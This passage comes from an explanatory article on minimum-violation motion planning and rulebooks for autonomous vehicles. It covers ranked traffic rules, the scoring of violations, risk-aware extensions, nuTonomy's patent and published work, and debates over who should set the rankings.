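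When the penalty counts transitions, each forbidden transition adds 1 even on a very short edge, so the penalty for a short stretch of route has no fixed limit. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues could therefore guarantee asymptotic optimality only for rules that do not use "next". For other rules, the planner still returns the best route in its graph, but that route may not approach the best possible one as the graph grows. For the same reason, the 2013 theorem probably does not cover the line-crossing rules as the simulations counted them.

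In the 2020 planner, avoiding collisions became the top-ranked rule. Staying on the road came second, and keeping clear of the parked vehicle and staying in lane shared the third class, each with weight 1. Every candidate route still has to reach the goal, so if obstacles block every path, the planner can return a route that drives through one of them, whereas the 2013 planner finds no route. Some other part of the software would then have to stop the car. The 2020 planner also measures a collision by how long the car overlaps the other vehicle, which has little to do with how much harm the collision causes.

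In the simulated test, the car had to overtake a stationary vehicle on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. After 800 samples, the version based on RRT* scored (0, 0, 12.7, 37.0), where the last number is the travel time. The car did not collide or leave the road, and the 12.7 came from driving too close to the stationary vehicle and outside its own lane. A version based on RRG, a related algorithm that keeps every connection it finds instead of one parent per state, scored (0, 0, 11.9, 35.5). Because the algorithms sample at random, a difference this small could be due to chance.

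### Moving traffic

All these planners are designed for a known environment that does not change during the drive. The labels depend on the car's position but not on time, so the planner cannot represent an oncoming car that will have passed in five seconds. This is the main objection to the method. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues acknowledged that the best route at one moment may become the least safe a moment later, for example if a parked vehicle moves off while the car is overtaking it. They compared this case to the collision between the MIT and Cornell cars in 2007.

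They had the planner replan constantly. In each cycle, it keeps the graph from the previous cycle, updates the car's position and the penalties on the edges, adds new samples and searches again for the best route. They thought RRG might suit this better than RRT*, because a connection that was useless in one cycle may be the best one in the next.

Members of the group had tried two alternatives. The 2011 work on the Urban Challenge treated traffic as an opponent. Wongpiromsarn, Ulusoy and colleagues (2012), in *Incremental Temporal Logic Synthesis of Control Policies for Robots*, instead assigned probabilities to the other agents' movements and looked for the policy most likely to satisfy the specification. Both approaches depend on a good model of the surroundings, and if the model is wrong, the car may have no valid plan. A minimum-violation planner returns the least bad route in its graph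 whatever has just happened, as long as some route still leads to the goal.

That is an advantage when something unexpected happens, but it does not fully answer the objection. Replanning only helps if a good option remains when the car detects the change. A planner that treats the parked vehicle as fixed does not account for the risk of pulling out beside it, and by the time the vehicle moves, every route may be bad. A sequence of plans can therefore lead to a bad outcome even if each plan would be the best one if nothing else moved.

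Chaudhari, Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli (2014), in *Incremental minimum-violation control synthesis for robots interacting with external agents*, accounted for other vehicles by treating driving as a game between the robot car and its environment. Each player tries to reach its own goal with as little violation as possible. They looked for a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player leads and the other follows. The algorithm works out the environment's best response to each route the robot might take, and the robot chooses the route that is best for itself given that response. Each round takes O(m² log² n) time, according to Chaudhari's thesis, which gives the method in detail. The algorithm converges to the equilibrium with probability one.

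In one example from the thesis, an obstacle blocks the robot's lane and another car is coming the other way. The robot crosses the line, and the oncoming car reaches its goal without breaking any rule. If the oncoming car starts closer to the obstacle, the robot still takes the same route, and the other car has to slow down to let it through, breaking a rule about keeping up speed. This looks like confident human driving and depends on the other driver knowing the robot's plan and giving way, which a driver looking at a phone will not do.

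The thesis also replaces the ranked list of scores with a single number. It multiplies violations in the i-th class by 2⁻ⁱ, converts each rule's resulting level λ to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 − e^(−λ), and adds the results. This does not preserve the ranking, although Chaudhari wrote that it does. A hundredth of a second on the sidewalk, in the first class, scores about 0.005, while five seconds in the wrong lane, in the second class, scores about 0.71. The planner would therefore choose the sidewalk, which the strict ranking forbids.

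Chaudhari did not think the game had solved the problem of traffic. The thesis cites unpredictable road users as the main reason self-driving cars were unlikely to be deployed on a large scale in cities in the near future.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, returned to probabilities while keeping the ranked rules. Each route now has a range of possible violations for each rule, because other people may react to it in different ways. The engineer chooses a measure of risk for each rule, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold below which the risk does not count. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is driving at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk 25 metres ahead. Slowing down makes it more likely that one of them will step out, because they may think that the car is giving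 way. Severity is the square of the speed at impact:

| Option | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Severity if one does | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| keep speed and move over 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently reduces the worst case but makes the average almost eight times as bad. If the engineer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the best option is to keep going, since it breaks no other rule. With a stricter limit, the car should brake hard, or move over if the engineer tolerates leaving the lane by a metre. Slowing gently is best under a worst-case measure with a threshold between 175 and 225. The rules are ranked the same way in every case, with pedestrians first, so an engineer who has ranked them still has to decide how much risk to accept on each.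 Someone also has to supply the probabilities, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues had said in 2020 that one reason to replan instead was that accurate probabilities are hard to get.

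## From ranked rules to rulebooks

Frazzoli founded the self-driving car company nuTonomy with the roboticist Karl Iagnemma in 2013, the year of the three papers. They applied for a US patent in 2016 and received it a year later. *Facilitating vehicle driving and self-driving* (Frazzoli and Iagnemma, 2017) describes a planner that works much like the ones of 2013. Its rules are LTL formulas with priorities and weights, and it measures violations as Tůmová did, by the number of labels to delete. Like MVRRT*, it grows a graph of motions that also tracks the automaton states, and it looks for the path with the lexicographically lowest list of costs.

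In their example, each list gives the path length, the number of lane boundaries crossed and the number of expected collisions, with the most important entry last. A trajectory with the list (25, 4, 0) is better than one with (10, 2, 1), because the shorter one has one expected collision. A trajectory with (12, 0, 0) is better than both.

The patent adds moving traffic to the 2013 scheme. Each node of the graph is a "world state" that includes the positions, speeds and estimated intentions of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. A simulator predicts how all of them will move if the car follows a given control policy, and the planner generates perhaps 200 candidate trajectories a second. The planner still discards any trajectory that hits a fixed object before scoring the rest against the rules, so it can compare an expected collision with another car against other outcomes, but not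 a collision with a lamp post.

The patent is weak evidence of what nuTonomy's cars run. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) is stronger evidence. Censi, Slutsky and their colleagues, including Frazzoli, all worked at nuTonomy, and they outline how the company's cars work. Engineers turn laws, ethical principles and local customs into rules and rank them in a rulebook. Developers then settle any remaining priorities, and a graph-based planner finds the trajectory that best follows the resulting rulebook. For this planner, they recommend "variations of minimum-violation motion planning" and cite all three 2013 papers and the patent. They warn in a footnote that the functions they describe may not match the company's products and that the example rules are only illustrations.

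### What a rulebook is

In a rulebook, a rule is any function that gives each possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. The rulebook consists of a finite set of these rules and a ranking. For any two rules, the ranking may put one above the other, make them equal or leave them unranked. If rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A must rank at least as high as C. Such a ranking is called a *preorder*.

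The ranking of the rules determines how outcomes compare. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, wherever x does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher-ranked one. In symbols, with r and r′ standing for rules:

x ≲ y if, for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is an r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).

If this holds in only one direction, one outcome is strictly better. If it holds in neither direction, the rulebook leaves the two outcomes unranked. Censi and colleagues proved that these comparisons never form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. They also proved that two outcomes tie only if they have the same score on every rule.

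If the rules form a single chain, the result is the lexicographic order of minimum-violation planning, as Censi and colleagues point out in a remark. A 2013 specification therefore translates directly into a rulebook. Each priority class becomes one rule, whose score is the weighted sum of the violations in that class. The classes form a chain, and the distance or travel time goes at the bottom. For Tůmová's road grid, the result is:

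| Rank | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sidewalk class | violation of "never be on the sidewalk" + 3 × violation of the rule against weaving onto it |
| 2 | direction class | violation of "never head the wrong way" + 3 × violation of the rule against weaving between lanes |
| 3 | distance | length of the route |

If the only outcomes considered are the routes that reach the goal without hitting an obstacle, this rulebook selects the same routes as Tůmová's planner.

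The weighted sums are an extra step, because equal rules in a rulebook do not automatically trade off against each other. If one route does better on the first of two equal rules and another does better on the second, the rulebook leaves the routes unranked. An engineer can then merge the two rules into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights. Censi and colleagues also allow ranking two unranked rules and adding a new rule below all the others. They proved that none of these three changes can reverse a strict preference that the rulebook already implies, so different people can refine a rulebook in stages.

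### From temporal logic to any score

The level of unsafety is always based on a temporal-logic formula. A rulebook can still use such formulas, but an engineer may choose a different measure for each rule or learn one from data. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues consider a score of 1 for any speeding, but then slowing down doesn't improve the score of a car that is already over the limit. They prefer to count the time spent above the limit, or to multiply that time by the largest excess. If only time counts, speeding for ten seconds with a top speed of 55 km/h is worse than speeding for four seconds with a top speed of 75 km/h. Under the second measure, the scores are 100 and 120, so the four-second violation is worse.

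For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the violation by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking as hard as possible then reduces the violation even when the car cannot avoid hitting someone.

This only helps if the planner is allowed to consider collisions. Censi and colleagues therefore forbid no outcome outright, since a car must still choose the least catastrophic option when every option is bad. An outcome also includes the movements of everyone else on the road, so a rule can depend on who caused a crash.

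A car with safety at the top of its rulebook will break the safety rule if every alternative breaks it more. Wongpiromsarn has since called safety "a hard limit that the system never crosses", which does not fit this well. The quotation is from *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, an Iowa State University press release about later work on rulebooks. A few paragraphs later she objects to hard limits because they give no guidance when a car cannot satisfy them, which is consistent with the formalism.

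### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate unranked rules with a car that has an obstacle in its lane and four possible trajectories. Trajectory a stops behind the obstacle. Trajectory b squeezes past within the lane, closer to the obstacle than the rules allow. Trajectories c and d leave enough room but cross the lane boundary, and d is the longer of the two. For simplicity, every rule except length has a score of 0 or 1:

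| Trajectory | Blockage | Clearance | Lane keeping | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

Suppose blockage ranks highest and length lowest, with clearance and lane keeping between them and unranked relative to each other. All the other trajectories are better than a because they get past the obstacle. Trajectory c is better than d because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. But b does better than c on lane keeping and worse on clearance, and no higher rule separates them, so neither is better than the other. Trajectory b is also shorter than c, but this cannot make up for its worse clearance because length ranks below clearance. Either b or c is an acceptable choice.

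Being unranked is different from being tied. Trajectory b is unranked against both c and d, but c is better than d. If "unranked" meant "equally good", c and d would have to be equally good too.

Ranking clearance above lane keeping gives the order c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the line. If lane keeping ranks higher, the order is b, c, d, a, and the car stays in its lane and passes with less clearance. Censi and colleagues ran both versions in a planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, and the planned paths changed as expected. They scored clearance by how far the car fell short of the required distance.

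Because blockage is itself a ranked rule, the car can also wait, which was not an option for the 2013 planners. If the lane were too narrow for b and the engineer ranked lane keeping above blockage, the car would stay behind the obstacle.

In another test, the car had to move into the left lane before turning at an intersection, but a stationary vehicle was in the way. Censi and colleagues merged two equally ranked rules, one against changing lanes too near the intersection and one against sharp turning. Changing the rules' relative weights changed the path. The ranking therefore replaces only some of the weights, and engineers still have to tune the rest.

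### Choosing what to hit

In the most striking test, the car could not avoid a collision. It was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving towards it at 1 metre per second. The vehicles existed only in the planner's model of its surroundings. Censi and colleagues limited braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, so the car needed 9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres to stop. If it braked in a straight line, it would still be moving at about 4 metres per second when it hit the vehicle in its lane.

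The collision score was the car's expected speed at impact. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it hit a vehicle, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. Censi and colleagues then split the collision rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by someone else. With this ranking, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the vehicle travelling against the direction of traffic.

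The planner therefore accepted a faster impact so that the car would not be at fault. The difference in speed was probably small in this test, but the ranking doesn't limit how large it can be. The planner would choose a collision at 15 metres per second that is somebody else's fault over one at 1 metre per second that is the car's fault. An engineer could rank a rule about harm to people above both rules, but two crashes rarely cause exactly the same harm, so fault would almost never affect the choice. Severity levels like those of Halder and colleagues would let similar crashes tie on harm, and fault could then decide between them.

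### Scores that do not add up

Allowing rules to use any score makes planning harder. The 2013 planners can discard all but the best route to each node because violations add up along a route. A rule about the closest approach to an obstacle instead takes the worst value anywhere on the route as its score, so a closer approach later can make earlier differences between routes irrelevant.

Suppose two routes reach the same node. One has come 0.2 metres too close to an obstacle and is 30 metres long, so it scores (0.2, 30). The other scores (0.5, 20). The planner keeps only the first. Ten metres further on, both routes would have to come 0.6 metres too close to another obstacle. The first route now scores (0.6, 40), which is worse than the (0.6, 30) the discarded route would have scored.

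Wongpiromsarn and colleagues tried scores from the rulebooks framework in their 2020 planner, including some that are not additive. They found that the planner loses its guarantee of asymptotic optimality under certain definitions, as it does with rules that use "next".

Unranked rules cause a related difficulty. If two partial routes are unranked, the planner must keep both, and the number it keeps can grow quickly. The developers at nuTonomy avoided this by ranking everything before the planner ran. In a 2026 article in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli instead look for all the plans that are optimal under an incomplete ranking. Iowa State University reports that their algorithms did this efficiently in tests and outperformed standard planners in situations where standard planners fail.

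The algorithms still need additive scores. In the work on risk, Wongpiromsarn notes that they also need each rule to measure risk by the average violation, so they cannot use the worst case. She suggests letting other planners, including ones based on machine learning, propose a few complete trajectories and using the rulebook only to compare them. Complete trajectories can be compared using any score. But the car can then choose only among the proposed trajectories, and there is no guarantee that any of them is good.

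Other groups have moved from graphs to continuous optimisation. At Motional, the company that succeeded nuTonomy, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, developed control strategies for ranked rules based on traffic law and on cultural expectations of reasonable driving. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a controller that allows violations through "slack" terms arranged in tiers by priority, and evaluates its driving with 25 rules. Two of these rules measure how closely the car follows a recorded expert drive, rather than legality or safety. One is violated if the car is more than 2.4 metres from the recorded position, even if its path is safer.

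Interest in the approach now extends well beyond Frazzoli's former colleagues. The programme for *Behavior Taxonomies and Rulebooks for Safety-Assured Autonomous Driving*, a workshop at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in Detroit in June 2026, included talks by Torc Robotics on training a machine-learned planner to follow traffic rules and by General Motors on scoring the severity of violations. The organisers described behavioural requirements for self-driving cars as still "fragmented, difficult to formalize, and hard to certify".

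### Who should rank the rules

The patent leaves the ranking to "the relevant bodies of regulations" and the preferences of users and operators. By 2019 Censi, Frazzoli and colleagues had taken a firmer position. They argue that national and global regulations should set the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate, and that engineers should not choose them. The only ranking they consider settled is that human safety comes first. Manufacturers could decide the priorities that don't concern safety or liability.

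The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, for cars that drove themselves within a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, down to "do not scare farm animals". Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, too many to debate sensibly one by one. The researchers proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which form only 66 pairs.

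Leaving some rules unranked lets lawmakers set part of the ranking and companies set the rest. Slutsky gives the example of a law that puts avoiding harm to people and property first but does not rank staying in lane against keeping away from the curb. Each manufacturer can rank those two as it likes, provided both stay below avoiding harm. The proof that refinements never reverse an existing preference supports this arrangement, but it covers a new rule only when the rule is added at the very bottom of the ranking. Suppose an international rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above comfort and has no rule about which side of the road to use. It ranks a smooth drive on the left above a bumpy one on the right. A country that drives on the right has to insert its own rule above comfort, which reverses that preference.

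A public debate also might not produce an agreed ranking. Wongpiromsarn cites a 2021 study that found people disagree about the best way to drive. Meanwhile, researchers choose the rankings themselves, sometimes with odd results. The 2026 controller, which has 25 rules, gives driving within 0.375 metres of a bike lane the same priority as coming within 0.625 metres of a pedestrian or cyclist.

Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, criticise rulebooks on different grounds. They point out that Censi and colleagues do not explain how to select a rulebook for a situation, and question whether a single rulebook can suit many situations. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, includes an example that supports the objection. An ambulance on duty may have to rank progress above the rules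 of the road and drive against traffic, but that ranking would be wrong for a taxi.

A later paper proposed a "situation-aware" rulebook in response to this point. Salem and colleagues acknowledge the response but think it falls short, because someone still has to decide which ranking suits which situation, and that decision rests on assumptions that the rulebook does not record. In their example, a car approaches a pedestrian who wants to cross the road. Its developers might reasonably assume that an adult away from the marked crossing will wait for the car to pass, but a child might step out, believing it has right of way. Salem and colleagues want developers to write down such assumptions while they design the car, so that others can find the ones that could lead to harm. Developers could do this and still use a rulebook, since Salem and colleagues object to the missing documentation rather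 than to ranking itself.

Some researchers prefer to write exceptions into the rules rather than rank the rules, an approach also used in the Urban Challenge work of 2011. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a system by Manas and Paschke in which a car may not cross a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle with caution. Such an exception can show that crossing the line was justified, whereas a ranking can only show that the alternatives were worse. A court may not accept that as a defence unless the law has adopted the ranking.
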